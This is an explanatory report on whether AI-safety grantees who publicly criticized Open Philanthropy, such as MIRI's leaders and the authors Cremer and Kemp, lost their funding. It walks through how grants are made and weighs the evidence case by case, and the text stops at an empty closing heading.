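# Grantees who publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, and what happened to their funding

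## How Open Philanthropy's grants are made, and how they end

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organization that advises wealthy donors on where their money could do unusual amounts of good. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy works on global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, and is by a wide margin the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm.

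Some researchers and organizations that depend on Open Philanthropy's funding have said in print that its AI strategy was wrong or that it was using poor judgment. Some of them later stopped receiving grants, and the criticism may sometimes have been the reason. Judging whether it was requires knowing how grants are made, because a grant can fail at several points and outsiders can see almost none of them.

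### The size of the funder

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

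Other totals differ because they count different grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for the technical safety team's grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest, reaches about $400 million for 2025 by adding up the publicly listed grants of two Coefficient funds. For the same year, it puts the advisory group Longview Philanthropy at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, at $35 million. These figures are rough, but the gap between Coefficient and the other two is too large for that to matter. The digest expects $350 million from Longview in 2026, but for most of the past decade a grantee who lost Open Philanthropy's support had no other funder of similar size to turn to.

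### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In the early years, when the project was still called GiveWell Labs, the partners assessed grants together and Good Ventures made the final decision. According to an early post on Open Philanthropy's website, staff might approach other donors if they thought a grant was important and Good Ventures did not.

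The basic division of labor has lasted. Staff investigate and then write a recommendation advising a donor to make a grant. The donor provides the money and can refuse to make the grant.

The two organizations are legally separate, but Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple whose money is at stake, help govern the people who advise them on spending it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of the board that governs the company employing the grantmakers. Moskovitz is also a member, along with the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell.

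Most of the money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, with a little over $200 million coming from other donors and roughly four-fifths from Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organization has directed about $7 billion over its history, most of it from the couple. Their wishes also set the pace of giving. When the organization promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in November 2026, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed the acceleration primarily to the couple's wish to spend faster.

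The organization took its new name on November 18, 2025, mainly because the other fifth had grown. For most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and outsiders kept treating the two as one after that was no longer quite true. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had always planned to advise many donors, and had never merged into Good Ventures for that reason. Two smaller reasons for the new name were that people kept confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations and that the word "Open" had become awkward. When the old name was chosen in 2014, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert. That "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organization grew, which is the reason that matters to anyone trying to work out why a particular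 grant ended.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose a small research group wants two years of salaries to study deception in AI models. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the funder would handle that request now. Most of the disputes over criticism date from when it was called Open Philanthropy, and details of the process may have differed then.

A grant investigator usually finds the group, though groups can also apply through the open calls for proposals that the organization sometimes runs. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior staff. If they agree the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator spends one to three months examining what the group would do, what could go wrong, and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. This takes the group around twenty hours. For complex or multi-year grants, the investigation takes more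 like four to six months. The investigator then writes a fuller case, and a manager and senior leaders decide, generally within a week or two, whether to give conditional approval. In 2026 the organization simplified this stage, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to Coefficient Giving.

The payer becomes involved only at this point, when staff send a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another entity, such as a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor suggests gifts). The payer runs legal checks and makes its own decision. In 2024, the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

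Over 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approved have ended in payment, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* adds that if a payer does refuse, staff can almost always find another way to get the grant paid. But staff who know that Good Ventures will not pay for some kind of work have little reason to investigate it for three months and then recommend a grant that will be refused. The percentage leaves out grants that were never recommended for this reason, so it doesn't show that the donor's veto is a formality.

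After the research group receives its money, the investigator checks in periodically, commonly every six months. The group must spend or formally commit the money by the grant's termination date and return anything left over, unless staff agree to an extension.

How a grant ends depends on its type, according to Coefficient Giving's guide for its farm animal welfare grantees. A one-off project grant usually ends without renewal. If the grant is renewable, the group can apply again, and staff carry out a new investigation much like the first, with more attention to what the group has achieved. If they decide against renewing, they often provide an "exit grant", another year of funding at the same level to ease the transition, though this is at the funder's sole discretion. Open Philanthropy's *Farm Forward* records an exit grant of $166,000 in January 2019 to a group campaigning for higher-welfare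 food purchasing. Practice in AI safety may differ.

A non-renewal happens when a grant runs its full term and no other grant follows. The funder does not take back money it has already promised, and it may make a final payment called an "exit grant". In an exit, a donor stops funding a whole kind of work, whoever does it, as Good Ventures did with several kinds in 2024.

### Why the cause of a lost grant is hard to establish

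Attribution is the claim that the criticism caused a funding change rather than merely preceding it. Nearly everything about the process above makes this hard to prove and about as hard to refute.

The fund databases cover the vast majority of grants made, usually within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. They do not cover refusals, so a critic who was refused a renewal looks the same in a database as one who never applied again. Until mid-2025 staff also wrote a short summary page for most grants, but those pages explained why the grant was being made. Even the page for the Farm Forward exit grant went to the grantee's own staff for review before publication, which made a blunt explanation unlikely. Public explanations for refusals tend to appear in forum comments or grantees' own posts.

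A research group that publishes an attack on its funder six months into a two-year grant will go on spending that grant for another eighteen months. In the meantime, the investigator may leave, the strategy may change, and the research may go well or badly. By the time the grant lapses, there are several possible reasons it wasn't renewed, and no cancellation letter to show when the funder made the decision.

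Having two organizations involved makes this worse. A rejection can mean that the investigator thought the work was weak, or that the investigator thought it was excellent but knew Good Ventures would not fund it. The group may never learn which. Assurances from one organization therefore give grantees limited protection. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grantmaking, has written that it is fine for grantees to disagree with the organization, but he could not promise the same on behalf of the donors.

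Outsiders also lack information that the staff have. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by Coefficient staff, lists "special funder access to private information about grantees" among the advantages of working there. When a grant is not renewed for no apparent reason, there may be an ordinary explanation that staff cannot decently publish, such as a manager who was bad at the job. The same silence could also hide a decision to punish a grantee for criticism.

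Coefficient Giving acknowledges that funders have unusual difficulty getting feedback on their work. Grantees who still hope for a renewal have an incentive to complain privately or not at all, so the public critics probably include a disproportionate number who have other funding or had already given up on this funder.

### What "criticized, then lost funding" is worth

In an invented example, a funder has 100 grants up for renewal in one year, and 20 of the grantees have criticized it in public. The funder ignores the criticism and renews three in four grants, judging only the quality of the work. If critics and non-critics do equally good work, about five critics will lose their funding.

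Each of the five criticized the funder in spring and lost its grant in autumn. About twenty of the eighty quiet grantees lost their grants too, but readers rarely hear about them because they have no story to tell. A reader who sees only the five accounts will think there is a pattern, even if every account is accurate.

If ten of the twenty critics had been refused funding, that would need explaining, but retaliation would not be the only possible explanation. People who think a funder's strategy is mistaken tend to do work that the strategy doesn't favor, so the same disagreement can lead to both the critical essay and the refusal. AI safety has too few documented cases to calculate such rates, which leaves the slower method of applying the same five checks to each case.

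1. The order of events. A refusal that came before the criticism cannot be a punishment for it. The date that matters is that of the decision, which may be long before the last payment. Private complaints can complicate this, since a funder may have known a grantee's views well before the public did.
2. The reasons each side stated. Both have an interest in how the story sounds, so a statement counts for more when it is awkward for the person making it: a donor who concedes that a grantee's public conduct played a part, say, or a critic who doubts that it did.
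3. What happened to similar grantees who did not criticize. If a whole line of work lost its money at once, one critic's loss needs no special explanation. (Unless the donor abandoned that line of work because of the critics in it, which is possible, if harder to show.)
4. What happened to critics who kept their funding. A single one is enough to sink the claim that criticism always costs a grantee its money. It does much less against the claim that criticism sometimes does, particularly if the surviving critic attacked a research strategy and the other attacked the donor's character.
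5. Rival explanations. These include weak results, a change of strategy, a higher bar for all grants, a donor worried about reputation, and another funder standing ready to pay. Shortage of money is a poor explanation in a year when the AI safety budget doubles, but not an impossible one, since Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, good ones included, even at its present rate of growth.

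A case counts if the critic had Open Philanthropy's support and publicly criticized the funder. The support could be direct or come through an employer, since many researchers are paid by an institute that holds the grant. Public criticism means a signed and published statement that disputes the funder's strategy, priorities or judgment. This leaves out private complaints, which may well be more common and could matter just as much to a funder, because outsiders cannot date them or check their contents. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, fails the first condition because it applied for money and was refused. It is worth including for comparison because it criticized the funder after the refusal.

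## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: open disagreement while grants grew, then no more grants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and is one of the oldest organizations in AI safety. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later started the website LessWrong. The "rationality community" grew up around it, and part of the AI safety field came out of that community. Open Philanthropy made five grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, about $14.8 million in all, while saying publicly that it doubted the research it was paying for. MIRI's leaders eventually said publicly that Open Philanthropy's views on AI were badly wrong. Open Philanthropy made no more grants to MIRI, although Moskovitz gave it $10 million in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations,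 and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

### What the reviewers examined in 2016

Most of MIRI's research at the time was part of Agent Foundations, an agenda for working out mathematically what good reasoning would look like in a very capable machine. One of the problems it covered was logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give each possible digit a one in ten chance. But standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including that digit. MIRI wanted a theory for reasoners that don't know all of those consequences.

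Very few people could judge whether this work was good or whether it would make AI safer, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually intensive review. MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra hire would add. Older papers might also have involved Paul Christiano, who was one of the judges.

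The other judges were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four judges read each written result, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result, "logical induction", was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, assessed it, based on a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

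Reviewers found most of the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on proof-checking software, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisors compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for AI safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) within twenty years.

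MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. It had given one of the papers only an 8% chance of a good rating from outsiders. Afterward, MIRI argued that the reviewers had mostly graded the difficulty of the proofs, when the real achievement was seeing which questions to ask. It also admitted that it had explained itself badly to Dewey. This reply is coherent, but if expert reviews come out the same for good and bad research, a funder can only rely on MIRI's own judgment of the work or stop funding it.

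Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It thought it could defend any annual figure from zero up to that, and in 2016 it settled on $500,000 as the best way to signal its attitude. The reviewers might be wrong, and MIRI had explained the problem of giving AI the right values years before most people took an interest. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review. Even MIRI's pessimism, the source of a disagreement that later turned bitter, counted in its favor, because Open Philanthropy wanted somebody in the field looking for ways the standard approaches could fail.

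Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating against it, complaining that it had put mainstream researchers off the subject and expecting it to keep doing so. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after a year, but in two or three years it would want a stronger case for the research, or some other new benefit, before it continued the funding. Those conditions are the closest thing on record to an official reason for ending the funding, and staff published them five years before the attacks described below.

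### Why the sums rose

| Awarded | Amount | Term | Investigator or committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Nick Beckstead, with Daniel Dewey |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Nick Beckstead |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining project | Claire Zabel |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |

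Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives two reasons for the large increase in 2017. First, a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had read the logical induction work and reviewed it very positively. Most of the advisors' opinions were still unfavorable, but staff now thought it much more credible that MIRI's research could prove extremely valuable. Second, staff had made several other AI grants, so a big one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. They aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

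The small grant in 2018 was for a side project. It paid for stipends that let programmers leave their jobs for three to six months and retrain for AI safety. Zabel recommended it as a discretionary grant.

The reasons for the size of the last two grants are less clear. In 2019 Open Philanthropy based the amount on the combined judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The 2019 grant came on top of the three-year grant from 2017, and Open Philanthropy added to it in November. The only published explanation was that the pros and cons looked much as they had before. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020, when the same committee set an amount almost three times as large. Its support for MIRI had grown from $500,000 a year to around $4 million, and only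 the 2017 increase came with new evidence about the research.

MIRI (2020) called the last grant its largest to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 money, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend, so losing Open Philanthropy's support could seriously damage MIRI.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* understates the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy had arranged for $1.46 million of it to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo then faced legal charges, and Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership before receiving any of his money. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole sum, but the donor's website lists only $6,243,750, their share under the original plan, so adding up the grants listed there gives too low a total. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050, which is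 within $2,000 of the sum of the five grants and therefore doesn't include a sixth.

### The attacks on Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports

While MIRI was spending the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy published research on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, thought this research put AI's arrival much too late and greatly understated the danger.

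Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known of these reports in 2020. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of the day, using six yardsticks, several of them biological. The yardstick based on one human lifetime of learning gave a median of about 10^28 arithmetic operations. The one based on every animal brain in evolutionary history gave about 10^41, ten trillion times more. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, down to a floor, while the amount of computation someone could afford kept growing. Transformative AI becomes feasible when the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. Weighing all six yardsticks together gave a median date of about 2050.

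Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with a long essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) His main objection was that engineers and evolution do the same job by different means, so we can infer very little about the resources one will need from what the other used. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on what its builders know, which nobody can work out by studying a brain. He later summarized the essay in a few lines in the discussion under his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that neither he nor Cotra knew when AGI would arrive, that her premises were plainly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

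People in that discussion partly defended the method. One argued that comparisons between natural and human-made versions of the same thing had roughly worked in a few other fields. He admitted that the support for this was thin (an eight-page document) but still thought every other way of forecasting AI was worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky argued that if the same model produces 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people must be starting with an intuition and choosing the parameters afterward. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be true, but a model that flexible was a weak basis for telling anyone that AI was thirty years away.

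The other target was a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith broke the danger into six conditions, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Yudkowsky called this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%, so an author who estimates each step a little too low can make almost anything look improbable. The method is sound if the estimates are properly conditional, but people tend to forget how much accepting one step should raise their confidence in the next.

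Soares reviewed the same report. He put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%, partly because he thought AI had come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Unlike Yudkowsky, Soares was one of the expert reviewers on Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy had asked for his review, so it is hard to treat it as an offense against the funder.

### The 2025 argument over who controlled the money

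Yudkowsky returned to both reports on December 20, 2025, this time connecting them to funding. He claimed that bad reasoning had led Open Philanthropy to believe in long timelines and a low risk of ruin, and that these beliefs had controlled its grants. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organization's view. By his account, they said MIRI should expect that sort of worldview to determine its chances of a grant, and should address those premises if it wanted one.

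This is one side's memory of an undated conversation, and Yudkowsky has reasons to tell it this way. It is still the most direct evidence of why the grants ended. It describes a funder turning down work because of a disagreement about AI, rather than punishing someone for disagreeing in public.

Yudkowsky invited people to prove him wrong with evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who expected AI in less than thirty years or put the risk of ruin above 10% had held real power over substantial amounts of money. He wasn't interested in hearing that Open Philanthropy tolerated dissenters or invited them to give talks.

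The most senior answer came from the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By the time of the exchange he put it above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier dates might fairly count as bad ones. He did not accept that bad forecasts had led to bad grants. Even a 10% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to justify urgent action, and he had spent a lot of time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that obeying the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. (MIRI has since largely given up that kind of research in favor of public advocacy, so he has a point.)

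Another long reply, apparently by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, addressed the claim about money more directly. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and more danger than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to how highly the organization ranked the cause. A reply on the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post added that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of ten to twenty years in 2017, and that people around it generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

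Yudkowsky was unmoved. He argued that when a funder says it mostly expects AI to be far off and survivable but will pay for some papers just in case, it gets papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know where their money comes from. Shlegeris called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes. One anecdote gives his view a little support. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley center that Open Philanthropy funded once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion, and the employee refused because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. The refusal frustrated the researcher, but it suggests that staff knew about the problem and tried to do something about it.

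Yudkowsky also pointed to Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views on AI. By his account, all the prize money went to essays arguing for later AI timelines or lower risk. Another commenter doubted that the contest revealed much, saying that Open Philanthropy hadn't seemed excited by the entries and had only taken the contest over from the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, after FTX collapsed.

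The 2016 review doesn't fit Yudkowsky's story very well either. The advisors' doubts about Agent Foundations were strongest for the case where deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years, so a funder with shorter timelines would have had more reason to turn that research down. A higher estimate of the danger might have helped MIRI, but only if the advisors had also come to think that its work reduced the danger.

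### Why no grant followed the one in 2020

Going by the dates, the end of funding could have been retaliation. The last grant ran for two years from early 2020, so Open Philanthropy would have decided whether to renew it around the end of 2021 or the start of 2022, close to Yudkowsky's essay and Soares's review. The 2025 post came far too late to affect that decision. But MIRI's views were known before 2021, and Open Philanthropy had described MIRI's pessimism in print before it made any of the larger grants.

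It is unclear whether MIRI asked for more money. Yudkowsky has written that he "did not much engage" with Open Philanthropy and put no more effort into it because he then thought it was broken beyond repair, which suggests that he was not seeking a renewal. He also believes that his 2021 essay had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. If he thought the essay had cost MIRI 60% of its budget, he would surely have said so, especially in a post about how the funder used its money.

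Meanwhile, MIRI announced in December 2020 that its leaders thought the research directions it had been betting on since 2017 had largely failed. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would eventually want a stronger case for the research, and the announcement weakened that case. MIRI (2025) says its focus on technical research ended around 2022 and describes its work since then as raising an alarm about the race to build superintelligent AI. Anyone considering a new grant in 2022 would have been evaluating an organization that no longer had the program the earlier grants had paid for.

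MIRI also had plenty of money. In May 2021 it announced a cryptocurrency gift of about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, more than all five Open Philanthropy grants combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million at the same time, and MIRI puts his total support at $5.4 million. MIRI didn't run another public fundraiser until December 2025. It had planned one for 2024 but called it off because it had just over two years of reserves. With that much money, MIRI had little reason to go through months of investigation by people whose judgment it didn't respect, and Open Philanthropy had just as little reason to urge it to take a grant.

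MIRI and Open Philanthropy also differ in temperament. When a potential donor complained in 2025 about the lack of a full list of outputs and costs, a reply in MIRI's name explained that it was really asking only one of two kinds of donors for money, the kind that would let it try odd things with small chances of success without justifying each one exhaustively. Open Philanthropy is about as pure an example as exists of the other kind.

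Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy was worried about its reputation, and there is some evidence for this. One participant in the 2025 discussion had heard a rumor that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy staff interviewed them, and that the staff feared losing credibility if they associated too closely with MIRI. This is secondhand, but Open Philanthropy did choose the size of its first grant partly for what it would signal, and it did complain about MIRI's effect on mainstream researchers. Yudkowsky's essay might well have embarrassed a funder with that worry enough to end its support. But the worry was most explicit in 2016, and the grants grew for four years afterward.

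No quieter grantee is similar enough to MIRI to show what would have happened to its funding without the criticism, since Open Philanthropy itself described MIRI's approach as highly unusual. The best available comparison is with MIRI's own past. MIRI openly disputed the 2016 review, and a year later it received a grant more than seven times as large. That shows that staff could tolerate disagreement about their technical judgment. Yudkowsky's essay was much ruder, though, and staff could have resented it even if they hadn't resented the earlier dispute.

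At least one senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff didn't seem to resent Yudkowsky's message that superintelligence would kill everyone. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, gave his personal view in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He said he and Yudkowsky differed over how confident anyone can be about such things, and he thought people who held Yudkowsky's view should be encouraged to argue for it loudly and repeatedly.

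The timing is almost the only evidence that the grants ended because of the criticism. Before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, MIRI had already lost faith in its own research and received a very large sum from other donors. Either would be enough to explain why the grants weren't renewed. The disagreement about AI probably mattered too, if Yudkowsky correctly remembers what staff told him.

The 2026 gift weakens that case further. MIRI announced the $10 million in June, less than six months after Yudkowsky's harshest public attack on the organization that advises Moskovitz. The gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had ever made to MIRI. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, that MIRI could no longer be funded. MIRI credited the money to Moskovitz by name, whereas in 2020 it had credited Open Philanthropy, so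 the gift is better evidence about the donor than about the grantmakers. Moskovitz may have felt differently in 2022. By 2026, MIRI also needed the money for the first time in years. Its winter fundraiser had brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million.

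## Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp: a critical paper and warnings about funding

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had much less protection than MIRI's leaders. They were early-career academics at institutes that depended on grants and studied existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In December 2021 they published a long critique of their field and reported that senior colleagues had warned them they could lose funding over it. Neither has identified a grant they lost because of it.

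### What the paper argues

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk had developed around an unusual set of values they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that we should explore enhanced or digital forms of life), total utilitarianism (the more happy lives the better, whoever lives them and whenever) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). Few people hold even one of these views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it risky for a field concerned with everyone's survival to depend on all three.

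Cremer and Kemp objected that definitions of existential risk contained value judgments. Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of people living fairly and sustainably without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used a more neutral phrase, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and suggested that we make ourselves safe first and work out what our potential is afterward. Cremer and Kemp replied that we can't spot threats to our potential until we know what it is. Almost everyone opposes extinction, and Cremer and Kemp wanted research on it kept separate from arguments about which future would be best.

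Cremer and Kemp also distrusted expected value calculations, which multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10^54 people will live in the future, a figure they took from Bostrom. The expected number is 10^52, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10^40 lives, far more than any ordinary good deed could save. But nobody can measure a change of one in a trillion, and putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is.

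Cremer and Kemp also argued that researchers tended to ask whether each danger could kill everyone by itself. This approach favors AI over climate change, because nobody can rule out a scenario in which AI kills everyone, while climate change might do its worst damage by weakening societies before another shock arrives. They worried that talk of extinction could give governments an excuse for emergency powers or mass surveillance, and they asked why the field so rarely considered not building dangerous technologies. They wanted a more diverse group of researchers, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policy proposals.

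### How much of this was about Open Philanthropy

The paper says little about Open Philanthropy. A footnote on the field's money lists its grants alongside gifts from Elon Musk and Buterin. The grants listed include more than $14 million for FHI, $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and $196 million for work on risks from AI. The main text mentions Open Philanthropy once, citing Karnofsky's essays on "the most important century" as an example of a funder echoing techno-utopian ideas. Cremer and Kemp didn't fault any particular grant. They complained more generally that billionaires and millionaires paid for a disproportionate share of the field and often advised it too.

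Cremer was much harsher in the post she put on the EA Forum to announce the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). She wrote that letting a handful of wealthy donors and their advisers steer a whole field was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, open up its funding decisions and protect whistleblowers. The post names Open Philanthropy only once, but a signed call to break up the big funders is plainly a criticism of the biggest one. (One commenter pointed out that only the funders themselves could carry it out, which made it unlikely to happen.)

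### The warnings before publication

By Cremer's account, more than twenty people reviewed the paper, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be skeptical. The published text was version 28. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved it, but others accused her and Kemp of bad intentions. Some said that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least didn't dominate, and that the field already welcomed criticism. Cremer wrote that these same people then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Often senior scholars, they told her and Kemp privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she and Kemp didn't know whether this was true.

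Cremer published none of these messages and named none of the people, to protect their privacy. Commenters asked what trying to stop the paper had involved beyond strong advice, but she didn't explain. Others gave her account some support. One commenter, Lukas, first thought that only a cartoon villain would give such a warning. After a private call with Cremer, he wrote that established researchers had discouraged publication because of funding. Another commenter, Joey, had heard similar advice several times from different people. Cremer's former adviser at FHI vouched for her sincerity, but he had no first-hand knowledge of the reviewers' discussions.

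All of this describes a predicted loss, in which someone other than the funder expects it to withhold money. In a threatened loss, the funder or someone speaking for it says it will withhold money if the criticism appears. An actual loss is a rejected application or a grant that isn't renewed, though someone still has to show that the criticism was the reason. Cremer reported no threat from Open Philanthropy or any other funder. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, which can hurt a young academic's career but wouldn't appear in a grants database.

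Cremer later wrote, though, that some of the people who expected trouble had influence over junior researchers' funding and posts. If someone who may help decide on your next contract tells you that a paper will make you unfundable, it is hard to hear that as a prediction rather than a threat.

### The funders' answers

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism whose work the paper criticized, said he was sorry about what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and invited anyone who wanted funding for this sort of criticism to email him. A commenter called Nick promised that the paper wouldn't count against them or their institutes in any funding decision he made. He was apparently Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's early grants to MIRI and was moving to run FTX's foundation. FTX collapsed the following November, which left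 less than a year to test any promise about its money. Someone answering for Open Philanthropy agreed with Nick, thought the paper made some valid points, and wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was interested in funding critiques too.

Assurances like these are weak evidence, since no funder would announce that it punishes critics. They still count for something, because a funder that later broke such a public promise would look terrible. Some critics inside the movement remained unconvinced. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique and very not open to others* (2023) argued that few deep critiques seem to win funding and that grantmakers tend to share the same background and opinions. It also cited the attempts to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper, but this repeats the same account and adds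 no independent evidence.

A commenter named Aaron, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own views, also replied. He noted that FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants from Open Philanthropy, and he couldn't imagine one paper ending those grants. CSER didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no such grants to lose.

Cremer mostly agreed with him. She and Kemp had asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy would retaliate and found the arguments unconvincing, and her own experience with its staff suggested the opposite. She was concerned that people further down the hierarchy had acted as if it would retaliate. This seems more plausible than a vindictive funder, and it may be harder to fix. Even if Open Philanthropy tolerated criticism, a senior academic who believed otherwise could talk a junior one out of publishing.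 The junior researcher would keep the grant, and nobody outside would hear about the paper.

One commenter reported publishing several critiques of Open Philanthropy grantees while working at another grantee, and thought that good arguments didn't get people into trouble. This is mildly reassuring, but criticizing a fellow grantee is safer than criticizing the funder.

### Was the paper any good?

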